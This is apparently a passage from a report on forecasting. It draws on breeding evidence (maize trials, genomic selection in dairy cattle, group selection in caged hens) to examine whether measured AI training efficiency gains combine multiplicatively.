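The selection intensity, i, is the same as before. The accuracy, r, measures how well breeders can predict genetic value in their trials, and σ_A is the additive genetic standard deviation on farms. If breeders select on each candidate's own performance, r is the square root of heritability, and i × r × σ_A equals the earlier i h² σ. The new term, r_G, is the genetic correlation between trials and farms, which the ordinary breeder's equation assumes is 1. It is 1 if genetic differences in trials carry over fully to farms, 0 if they are unrelated to differences on farms, and negative if the candidates that do best in trials tend to do worse on farms.

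In Duvick's results, decades of selection for yield at farm densities left yield at one plant per square meter unchanged. Either the genetic correlation between yields at the two densities was close to zero, or the hybrids hardly differed genetically in yield at the wide spacing. Either way, a breeder who tested plants at that spacing would have learned little about their yield on farms.

Cooper and colleagues calculated the correlation between yields in breeding trials and on farms for 15 types of wheat in northeastern Australia, using 27 environments designed as trials and 26 chosen to represent farms. The overall correlation was 0.70. Yields under mild drought in the trials predicted yields under mild drought on farms well, but under severe drought there was no relationship, probably because farm crops also faced other stresses. The correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.07 when Cooper and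 colleagues varied how often each kind of drought occurred in the trials and on farms.

*Genome Wide Association Study for Drought, Aflatoxin Resistance, and Important Agronomic Traits* reports correlations from 0.63 to 0.95 in maize trials with and without water stress in College Station, Texas. The correlation between watered and stressed plots was 0.76 in 2011 and 0.94 in 2012, so the same pair of treatments can give quite different values between seasons.

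The next table applies these correlations to a breeding program whose trials predict a gain of 100 kg per hectare a year, assuming that genetic differences are as large on farms as in trials.

| Genetic correlation | Source of the value | Predicted gain on farms (kg per hectare a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Ordinary breeder's equation | 100 |
| 0.95 | Most similar Texas trials | 95 |
| 0.70 | Australian wheat | 70 |
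| 0.63 | Least similar Texas trials | 63 |
| −0.07 | Worst simulated case for wheat | −7 |

A forecaster who extends the trend in farm yields can mostly ignore a constant correlation below 1, because the trend already reflects it, but a falling correlation would make the forecast too high. In a 2026 talk, Messina and Cooper described the correlation as high today but warned that climate extremes and new cropping systems could make it much lower. Suppose the correlation has been 0.90, so farms have gained 90 kg a year, and the forecaster predicts 900 kg over the next ten years. If it then drops by 0.05 a year, from 0.90 in the first year to 0.45 in the tenth, farms gain only 675 kg. The trials still show a gain of 1,000 kg, so the drop doesn't appear in their results. To notice it, breeders would have to keep comparing the same varieties in trials and on farms, but Cooper and colleagues observe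 that breeders usually assume a high correlation and rarely measure it.

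## Dairy cattle and caged hens: selection that changes its own conditions

In maize, trial results can become less predictive of farm results because the climate or farming methods change. Selection can also change the conditions for its own next round, as AI would if it sped up AI research. Dairy breeders learned to choose parents by their DNA, and as more breeders used the method, they produced data that made it more accurate. In caged hens, choosing the birds that laid the most eggs could favor aggressive birds and lower the output of the whole cage.

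### Ranking calves by their DNA

A bull gives no milk, so dairy breeders used to judge bulls by their daughters, a practice called progeny testing. *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) sets out the Canadian timetable. Breeders mated a young bull at one year of age, then waited for its daughters to be born, grow up and finish a first lactation, so they could not judge the bull until 64 months after its conception. Schaeffer assumes that companies tested 500 Holstein bulls a year, at about 50,000 Canadian dollars each, to find 20 worth using.

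Genomic selection replaces most of this wait with a prediction. Breeders assemble a training set of animals with both performance records and DNA readings at thousands of markers, places in the genome where animals commonly differ. A statistical model estimates how much each marker's variants raise or lower the trait. Breeders then read a newborn calf's markers and add up the estimated effects. ICBF's *Genomic Selection in Irish dairy cattle breeding* (2008) explains that a marker can be useful without being a gene that affects the trait, as long as it lies close enough to one that calves usually inherit the two together.

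To compare the two methods, breeders need the gain per year. Putz, in *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response*, a textbook chapter, gives the annual form of the equation:

gain per year = i × r × σ_A / L

The intensity i, accuracy r and additive genetic standard deviation σ_A are the same as before. The generation interval L is the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

Suppose i is 2 and σ_A is 600 kg of milk. With progeny testing, an accuracy of 0.85 and a generation interval of six years, the gain is 2 × 0.85 × 600 / 6 = 170 kg a year. Genomic selection, with an accuracy of 0.65 and an interval of three years, gives 2 × 0.65 × 600 / 3 = 260 kg a year. The gain per generation falls from 1,020 to 780 kg, but each generation takes half as long, so the annual gain rises by 53 percent. At that interval, genomic selection gives a larger annual gain than progeny testing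 as long as its accuracy stays above 0.425.

### Schaeffer's forecast and the measured gains

Schaeffer applied this equation to the four routes by which parents pass on genes in a dairy population. The yearly gain, in genetic standard deviations, is the sum of i × r over the four routes divided by the sum of their generation intervals.

| Route | Progeny testing: i × r | Interval (years) | Genomic selection: i × r | Interval (years) |
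|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sires of bulls | 2.04 | 10 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Sires of cows | 1.05 | 6 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Dams of bulls | 1.45 | 5 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Dams of cows | 0.14 | 3 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Total | 4.68 | 24 | 4.55 | 6 |

The forecast gain rises from 0.195 to 0.758 a year, a factor of 3.9. All of the increase comes from the shorter intervals, because the total for i × r falls slightly.

However, a one-year interval is impossible because, in Schaeffer's own timetable, a bull mated at one year of age has its first calves nine months later. Replacing the three one-year intervals with 1.75 years lowers the forecast to a factor of 2.8. These figures come from a manuscript dated February 2006. The version published that August predicted only a doubling, perhaps partly because of a similar correction.

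The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, Cole (2025) credits García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) with confirming the doubling in national data. They found that the average age of Holstein bulls' sires when the bulls were born fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and that the average age of their dams fell from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. More recent figures come from Cole, from *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, and from Milk SA, a South African dairy organization that summarizes a 2023 study of US breeds.

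| Trait | Genetic gain after genomic selection, compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein yield | 50 to 100% faster | García-Ruiz and colleagues |
| Fertility, productive life and udder health | 3 to 4 times as fast | García-Ruiz and colleagues |
| Protein yield, bulls | Almost doubled | Cole |
| Fat yield, bulls | About 50% faster | Cole |
| Net merit, an index of lifetime profit | $85 a year, up from $40 | *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* |
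| Largest increase, Holsteins and Jerseys | 192% faster | Milk SA |

The published forecast was about right for overall profit, too high for fat yield and too low for fertility. Most of the error in the manuscript's higher forecast for yield came from the generation intervals it assumed. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* reports that after five years of genomic selection, the four US intervals had fallen from about 7, 7, 4 and 4 years to about 3, 5, 3 and 3.6. With these intervals and Schaeffer's original values for i × r, the predicted gain rises by 46 percent, which is close to the bottom of the measured range for yield.

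Intervals have continued to shorten since then. In their 2023 presentation *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco cite two Holstein intervals that fell to 2.2 years, one from 9.4 and the other from 6.0. Cole considers further reductions unlikely without advanced laboratory methods, so a forecaster should not extend the post-2009 acceleration as though intervals would keep shortening.

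The larger increase for fertility follows from how accuracy depends on data. Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, use the formula

r = √(Nh² / (Nh² + Mₑ))

where N is the number of animals with both DNA and performance records and Mₑ is the number of chromosome segments that animals inherit independently, about 15,000 in Holsteins. With 20,000 animals, the accuracy is 0.56 for a trait with a heritability of 0.35 and 0.25 for one with a heritability of 0.05. With 580,000 animals, it is 0.96 and 0.81. More data therefore help the less heritable trait far more. The formula assumes ideal conditions, so real accuracies are probably lower.

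Breeders got much more data than they expected. According to Cole, they had assumed that only genetics companies would pay for DNA tests, mainly on bulls. But farmers began testing their own heifers to decide which to breed from, and the US database now holds about 9.5 million genotypes from females and fewer than 0.7 million from males. Better predictions made testing worthwhile, and at least some of the tested cows later supplied records that improved the predictions.

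Genomic selection explains only part of the improvement in fertility. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that from 1964 to 2004, US Holsteins' annual milk yield rose by 79 percent while the time they needed to conceive lengthened by about 30 days. An unselected line kept in the same conditions showed no such decline in fertility. Hill (2008), in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, reports that breeders had already responded by giving fertility and health more weight in their selection. A comparison of trends before and after genomic selection therefore also includes the effect of those new weights. The earlier trends in fertility, productive life and udder health were also close to zero, so small errors in measuring them would greatly change a ratio such as "fourfold".

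These gains are also estimates from the same kind of statistical model that breeders use to choose the animals. Hill cautions that the estimates are unbiased only if the heritabilities in the model are correct, and Misztal and Gowane add that outdated heritabilities can exaggerate the trend. The risk seems small for milk in US Holsteins, because Misztal and Gowane calculate a current heritability of 0.33, close to the assumed 0.35. Cole also cites a study of heifers' later performance in which the realized gains sometimes exceeded expectations.

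In France, *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found smaller increases. Annual gains rose by 50 percent in Montbéliarde bulls, 71 percent in Normande and 33 percent in Holstein, while generation intervals fell by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2 respectively. Annual gains rose less than the shorter generations alone would have produced, so the gain per generation fell by about 10 percent in the first two breeds and by a third in Holsteins. A drop of this size could come from lower accuracy on young bulls, as in the worked example, or from a loss of genetic variance.

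### What faster selection uses up

Before the method came into use, researchers disagreed about its effect on inbreeding. Schaeffer hoped that choosing more carefully among cows would ease the problem, and Ruiz Lopez (2018) recalls that lower inbreeding rates were among the promised benefits. In a 2008 report, ICBF predicted higher rates because generations would be shorter. Both could be right, because inbreeding can increase more slowly per generation but faster per year. Suppose the increase falls from 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points per generation while the interval between generations falls from six years to three. The yearly increase then rises from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

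ICBF's prediction fits the Holstein data better. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient of genotyped North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 for animals born in 2011, the year the first offspring of genomically selected sires were born, to 0.15 for those born in 2016. Doublet and colleagues found faster inbreeding in French Holsteins but no significant change in the other two breeds they studied.

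Selection also reduces genetic variance, and shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection per decade. Some reported falls in heritability are large, but the evidence is mixed. The figures below come from Misztal and Gowane, a dissertation by Hidalgo (2021), and a study of broilers (chickens bred for meat) by Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023), *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*.

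| Population and trait | Earlier or assumed heritability | Later estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs, growth | Start of a 10-year period | About 50% lower | Hidalgo |
| Pigs, fitness | Start of the same period | About 25% lower | Hidalgo |
| Broilers, growth | 0.30 | 0.14 | Misztal and Gowane |
| Another pig population, growth | 0.21 | 0.26 | Misztal and Gowane |
| US Holsteins, milk | 0.35 | 0.33 | Misztal and Gowane |
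| Broilers over 23 years, growth and egg production | Genetic variance fluctuated | No overall decline | Sosa-Madrid and colleagues |

In the first broiler population, multiplying the selection differential by the old heritability would have predicted more than twice the actual gain. The company that supplied the data now uses a heritability of 0.13. Misztal and Gowane list the last study in the table among those that detected rapid changes, although that study's summary reports no overall decline.

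Loss of variance under simple additive genetics probably can't explain a halving of heritability. In Misztal and Gowane's simulation, breeders chose the best 13 males and 10,000 females from 40,000 animals each generation, and heritability fell from 0.40 to 0.33 over six generations. A newer simulation, in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar decline, from 0.35 to 0.30. Heritability also falls if non-genetic variation increases. The American Society of Animal Science (ASAS, 2024) describes a broiler population in which genetic variance fell while the remaining variance rose.

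Relationships between traits can also change, and even reverse. Misztal and Gowane give the example of thinness and productive life in Holsteins. When cows gave less milk, a thin cow was typically putting its energy into milk rather than fat, and thin cows stayed longer in the herd. As yields rose, cows needed fat reserves to get through the middle of lactation, and the genetic correlation turned negative. Breeders who kept using the old correlation would have selected for cows that left the herd sooner.

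Such side effects are worst in traits with few records. Misztal and Lourenco estimate that cattle breeders have about as many fertility records as performance records, while pig breeders have one fertility record for every 15 performance records and breeders of laying hens have one for every 200. In their pig example, genomic selection improves growth by 0.65 standard deviations per generation but improves the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02. They also list informal industry reports of poorer sow survival, higher calf mortality and greater sensitivity to heat. These reports lack control groups, so they justify collecting data but are not evidence of a cause.

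### Prediction models that age

A model trained on one generation gradually becomes less accurate for later ones. Reproduction separates markers from the genes they stand for. If parents pass on a marker and a gene separately in 1 percent of eggs and sperm, about 90 percent of the original association remains after ten generations. If they do so in 10 percent, about 35 percent remains. Selection also shifts gene frequencies, and if genes interact, as they seem to in the Virginia chickens, those shifts also change the effects the model has estimated. In the broilers ASAS describes, the marker effects changed over time. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* suggests that genomic selection may speed up such changes and make old data less useful.

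The remedy is to retrain the model on recent animals. *Comparison of host genetic factors influencing pig response to infection* notes that accuracy falls as more generations separate the training animals from the candidates, so breeders need new records as well as new DNA tests. The decline can be slow, though, and Hidalgo found that with ample data, predictions for animals without new records remained quite stable.

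Continued measurement of cows has proved essential, according to Cole, though many people asked when genomic selection began whether breeders could now spend less on measuring. A program that stopped measuring would keep producing rankings, but without new records nobody could see how far their accuracy had fallen.

### Hens that lower their cage-mates' output

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where some birds peck, injure or even kill others. A hen's egg count then depends on its neighbors' genes as well as its own. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in reference to biological groups*, added this to the theory of selection by giving each gene a direct effect on its carrier and a social effect on every other member of the group. When a variant spreads through a population living in groups of n, the average changes by

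direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a genetic variant makes a hen lay 2 more eggs a month but makes each of her cage-mates lay 0.4 fewer. If every hen carries it, output in a cage of nine changes by 2 − 8 × 0.4 = −1.2 eggs per hen, because each hen has eight cage-mates. In a cage of four, output would rise by 0.8 eggs per hen. A breeder who tested hens one to a cage would see a gain of 2.

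Selecting the individual hens that lay the most eggs favors this variant even though it lowers the average. In a cage with one carrier, that hen lays 2 more eggs than before and the others each lay 0.4 fewer, which puts the carrier 2.4 eggs ahead. The breeder sees a large selection differential and a heritable trait, so the ordinary equation predicts that egg production will rise.

For a whole population, Griffing's theory makes the response to selection depend on how direct and social effects vary together. Let V_D be the genetic variance of direct effects, V_S that of social effects, and C the covariance between them, which is negative if productive hens tend to harm their neighbors. For cages filled at random, the responses are proportional to these expressions:

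choosing individual hens: V_D + (n − 1)C

choosing whole cages: V_D + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²V_S

With V_D = 4, V_S = 0.16, C = −0.64 and nine hens per cage, the first expression is −1.12, so selecting individual hens lowers the average. The second expression is 4, so selecting whole cages raises it. The second expression can't be negative, because it is the variance of a hen's total effect on its cage.

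### Selecting whole cages

Muir began testing this on a line of White Leghorns in 1982 (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed the daughters of each sire together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Grouping relatives makes cages differ more from one another, so selecting among them has a larger effect. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages. The hens had untrimmed beaks, so those sharing a cage could seriously injure each other.

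Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to about 9 percent within two more generations, similar to mortality among control hens living alone. Average survival during the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the rate of lay rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Survival roughly doubled while the rate of lay rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

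The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the comparison included no unselected hens in group cages. The fall in mortality from 68 percent is therefore a difference between years, and mortality in the second generation may have been unusually high. But a good year alone is unlikely to have lowered mortality in crowded cages to the level of hens caged alone.

In a second experiment, Muir kept selecting individuals but changed the scoring method. *Incorporation of competitive effects in forest tree or animal breeding programs* (Muir, 2005) describes two lines of Japanese quail selected for weight at six weeks over 23 cycles. In one line, the statistical model estimated only each bird's direct effect on its own weight. In the other, it also estimated each bird's effect on its pen-mates, and Muir selected on an index of both. Weight rose by 0.52 g per cycle in the second line and changed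 by −0.10 g per cycle in the first, which was not distinguishable from zero. Mortality rose only in the first line.

The quail result is weaker than it first appears. Each slope has a standard error of 0.25 g, so the difference of 0.62 g is only about 1.8 standard errors. There was also only one line per method, and the mouse and fly experiments showed how far lines under identical selection can drift apart. The result still suggests that breeders can account for social effects without measuring behavior, which would be useful because such measurements are slow and can mislead. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* notes that direct selection on behavior requires observing hundreds or thousands of birds, and that birds that seem docile may be too frightened to move.

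Hill reports that in 1955 Dickerson worried about the limits of selection for egg production, partly because gains in the breeders' own flocks were not reaching farms. Later trial results were reassuring. In one trial, hens from a line left unselected since 1950 laid at a rate of 57 percent, compared with 73 percent for a 1993 commercial strain.

Beak trimming may have helped to hide the social effects. If trimming cuts the harm to each neighbor from 0.4 eggs to 0.1, the variant in the example changes the average by 2 − 0.8 = +1.2 instead of −1.2. Hill describes German tests in which mortality among laying hens had been falling until the test stations stopped treating beaks, and then rose. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier decline would have missed that it depended on beak treatment.

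### Which feedbacks the breeders foresaw

Breeders mostly foresaw the direction of these feedbacks. Schaeffer expected the shorter intervals and planned to re-estimate marker effects every year or two. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* reports that Falconer warned in 1960 that selecting on several traits at once would make them conflict more. Variants that improve every trait spread first, so the remaining variation comes mainly from variants that help one trait at another's expense. A review quoted by Misztal and Lourenco warned that DNA techniques might raise production faster and bring "more dramatic consequences" for behavior and immunity. Griffing's theory allowed for a response in the opposite direction to selection almost 30 years before Muir published the hen results.

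They were much less successful with size and timing. Studies from before genomic selection had found that heritabilities and genetic correlations changed only slowly, so researchers discovered the rapid changes in pigs only when they re-estimated these parameters. The hens' survival improved faster than Muir had expected. The clearest failure was in predicting the demand for DNA tests, which depended on what farmers would do with the results, and the breeder's equation has no term for that.

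## Combining training improvements: do the gains add up?

In experiments on small models in 2025 and 2026, combining training improvements mostly produced smaller gains than the product of the separate ones. Forecasters often assume that the gains multiply, so that if one improvement halves the computation needed to reach a given performance and another cuts it to a third, the two together cut it to a sixth. Whether some interventions helped or harmed a model also depended on how developers had trained it earlier.

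### Measuring one gain, then two

To measure a compute efficiency gain, researchers train models of several sizes with the old and new methods and plot performance against computation. They then compare how much computation each method needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* pictures the improvement as a shift of the whole curve to the left. If the curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale of computation, the gain is the same everywhere. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with computation. Such an improvement is called scale-dependent, and a single figure for its gain holds only at the scale where researchers measured it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of computation.

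The usual way to study several improvements is ablation. Researchers start from the complete modern method, put back the old version of one component, and record how much more computation the model needs. Ten improvements require 11 versions of the model, while testing every combination would require 1,024. The savings come at a price, as these invented figures for two improvements show:

| Version | Computation needed |
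|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 100 |
| A only | 100 |
| B only | 80 |
| Both | 40 |

Removing A from the complete method raises the computation from 40 to 80, and removing B raises it to 100. Ablation therefore gives gains of 2 and 2.5, with a product of 5, but the old method uses 100, so the true combined gain is 100/40 = 2.5. Adding each improvement separately to the old method gives gains of 1 and 1.25, with a product of 1.25. Ablation overstates the total by a factor of two, and adding one at a time understates it by the same factor. With two improvements, the errors are always equal in size and opposite in direction, for the same reason that breeding's share of the maize gain depended on the order of the changes.

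So ablations can overstate the total gain even when the improvements work better together than apart, as in this example, where A is useless without B.

### Crossing model recipes with data sets

Patel and Han (September 2026), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite on the effect of newer data, tested combinations directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of training text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe includes the model's architecture, its optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and its training settings. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

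Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they varied model size and used the size with the lowest loss. They compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss on one fixed text because the models had learned from different text.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the change from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute efficiency gain of 12.0, and the change in recipes gave 3.7. To look for interactions, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted an additive model:

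score = overall average + effect of recipe + effect of data

This explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

The other 12 percent contains any interactions between recipes and data, along with random differences between training runs and noise in the benchmarks. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once, so they could not separate these sources. Repeated runs of the same combination would have shown how much was noise.

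Even a small interaction variance can matter to a forecaster. In the two-gene example from the chapter on chickens, 89 percent of the genetic variance was additive at the start, yet each gene's effect more than doubled as the other gene spread. The 88 percent also describes the whole grid, while a forecaster cares most about the corner that combines the newest recipe with the newest data.

Patel and Han found that changing recipe and data together produced a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 12.0 × 3.7 = 44. Their uncertainty range for the annual figure, 1.49 to 1.65, corresponds to a six-year total of 11 to 20, well below 44. The recipes and data sets look nearly independent when judged by benchmark scores, but these figures suggest that their combined gain in computational efficiency is only about a third of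 what independence would imply.

### How the measuring scale creates an interaction

Both results can be right, because whether two improvements interact depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose better data and a better recipe each make training 10 times as compute-efficient, and together make it exactly 100 times as efficient. Suppose also that loss, measured above the lowest level any model could reach, falls by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near 100 percent.

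| Measure | Neither | One improvement | Both | Sum of separate gains | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log₁₀ of the efficiency gain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss above its floor | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.631 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Score on a hard benchmark (%) | 5 | 27 | 73 | 44 | 68 |
| Score on an easy benchmark (%) | 50 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 48 |

The improvements are independent on a log scale of compute. They seem to weaken each other slightly on the loss scale, reinforce each other strongly on the hard benchmark, and be largely redundant on the easy one, even though the models are the same in every row.

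The reverse can also happen, where scores add up but efficiency gains do not multiply. Suppose better data adds 6 points to a score, a better recipe adds 3, and a model with either improvement alone gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in computation. The better data is then equivalent to 10^(6/5), or about 16, times as much computation, and the better recipe to about 4 times as much. The model with both improvements is 9 points ahead. If its score also climbs faster, by 7.5 points per tenfold increase, those 9 points are equivalent to only 10^(9/7.5), or about 16, times as much computation, while multiplying the separate gains would give about 64. Steeper curves like this could explain Patel and Han's shortfall, though noisy scores could account for part of it.

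Changing the measurement scale cannot remove an interaction that reverses a ranking. If a data set helps a new recipe but harms an old one, it does so whether researchers measure score, loss or the logarithm of either.

### Gains that grow with computation

Earlier estimates of progress came from published results rather than new experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues, who cite a total gain of about 22,000-fold from the same work, tried to find out which improvements produced it.

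Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, reversing one improvement at a time, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights). The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word position gave 1.44, moving the normalization step gave 1.87, and simplifying that step gave 1.09. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast training adjusts the weights, made less than 5 percent difference. If these gains multiplied, the combined factor would be 3.55, but reversing all of the changes at once made a difference of only 1.33.

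They explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts are not designed for it. A test that replaced only the engine would then overstate how much of the car's progress came from engines.

A comparison that also includes the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, gives a combined gain of 7.9 against a predicted 21.7. This adds little independent evidence, because the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures. Without that factor, the combined gain is the same 1.33 against a predicted 3.55. The size of this shortfall also depends on the method. Gundlach and colleagues got 1.33 by comparing curves fitted to many models, but individual training runs give 2.7, which removes most of the discrepancy.

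Rough estimates from the literature for improvements they did not test brought the small-scale total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with computation. In their fits, excess loss (loss above its floor) is proportional to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the computation used in training. A tenfold increase in computation therefore lowers the Transformer's excess loss by about 19 percent. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much computation (10^(0.093/0.067)) for the same reduction. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM thus grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation. Within the range of the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

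The other scale-dependent improvement is a better division of computation between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" analysis recommended increasing both by about the same factor. The two rules perform similarly at modest scales, but their performance diverges as computation grows.

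Extended to the computation of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, these results give the following estimates:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla division of computation | 3.7 |
| All other improvements counted | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain. This total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, but the two estimates don't really conflict. A 3,360-fold gain over the period means the required computation halved about every 11 months, which is within the earlier confidence interval.

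The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects to extending such results over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the difference between the Transformer and LSTM slopes were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves kept the same values at 10¹⁶ operations. They also point out that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

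The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study with a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and another with a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain increased with computation.

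Results from a competition suggest that progress is slower at a fixed small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible on the same data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* combines these records with earlier replications of GPT-2 and estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at that size, so even this rate may overstate the gains for larger models.

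When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero. A forecaster who extended the 63 percent trend would be predicting the effect of using more computation, not the discovery of better methods. If developers stopped increasing their computation, that growth would stop even if researchers worked as hard as before. This also complicates estimates of the returns parameter, r.

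### Why data and architecture can both come first

Patel and Han attribute most of the gain to data, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to a change in architecture, but the two experiments measured largely different things.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2012–2023 |
| Oldest model | GPT-2, a Transformer | LSTM |
| Training data | Seven data sets | One data set |
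| Division of computation | Best division for every combination | Kaplan's rule included by calculation |
| Performance measure | Benchmark scores | Loss |
| Largest source of gain | Data, 12.0 | LSTM to Transformer, 352 (extrapolated) |

Patel and Han's experiment could not detect either of the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, because the Transformer was already in use in 2019 and every combination in the grid had a well-chosen model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so they could not detect a gain from better data. Where the experiments overlap, their results agree fairly well that changes to the Transformer itself have brought only modest savings at small scale. Patel and Han found a factor of 3.7, and Gundlach and colleagues found 1.33 to 2.7 for a shorter list of changes.

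They disagree more about data. Gundlach and colleagues allow a factor of at most about 3, based on earlier comparisons of web data sets. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain the higher figure of 12.0. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that a popular filtered data set may simply resemble one of the benchmarks researchers use to test it. Patel and Han accept that coding or problem-solving benchmarks would probably have favored different data.

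Patel and Han's result is also limited evidence about leading systems because it comes from small models. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb much more, and strict filtering may force developers to repeat the same text many times. Forethought describes a study in which filtering helped less as computation increased, until using all the data worked best. Many changes to model recipes keep very large training runs from failing, so they would hardly help a run at 10¹⁹ operations. Both effects suggest that data's advantage over recipes is smaller in the largest models. However, Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or newly collected expert data, which could increase data's advantage.

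### When one stage of training changes the next

After pretraining, developers continue training the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and many then use RL. If the stages were independent, a better pretrained model would keep the same lead after the later stages.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More pretraining always helped before fine-tuning, but afterward the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a reasoning benchmark. It performed roughly as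 well as a model with half as much pretraining.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining thus improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the added damage exceeds the improvement. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can keep the model from learning the new task well.

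The reversal did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is unsurprising if the reversal depends on the number of tokens per parameter. The smaller model began to deteriorate at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger ones had reached only about 430. At the smaller model's ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to deteriorate only after about 17 trillion tokens.

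The benefit of a change to pretraining can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, varying the worked reasoning examples they included. One model was pretrained on a large, varied collection of examples, and another on the same collection plus a small, high-quality set. Their average scores after pretraining were nearly identical, at 64.09 and 64.07. After both were fine-tuned on the high-quality set, the model that had also been pretrained on it scored 4.25 points higher.

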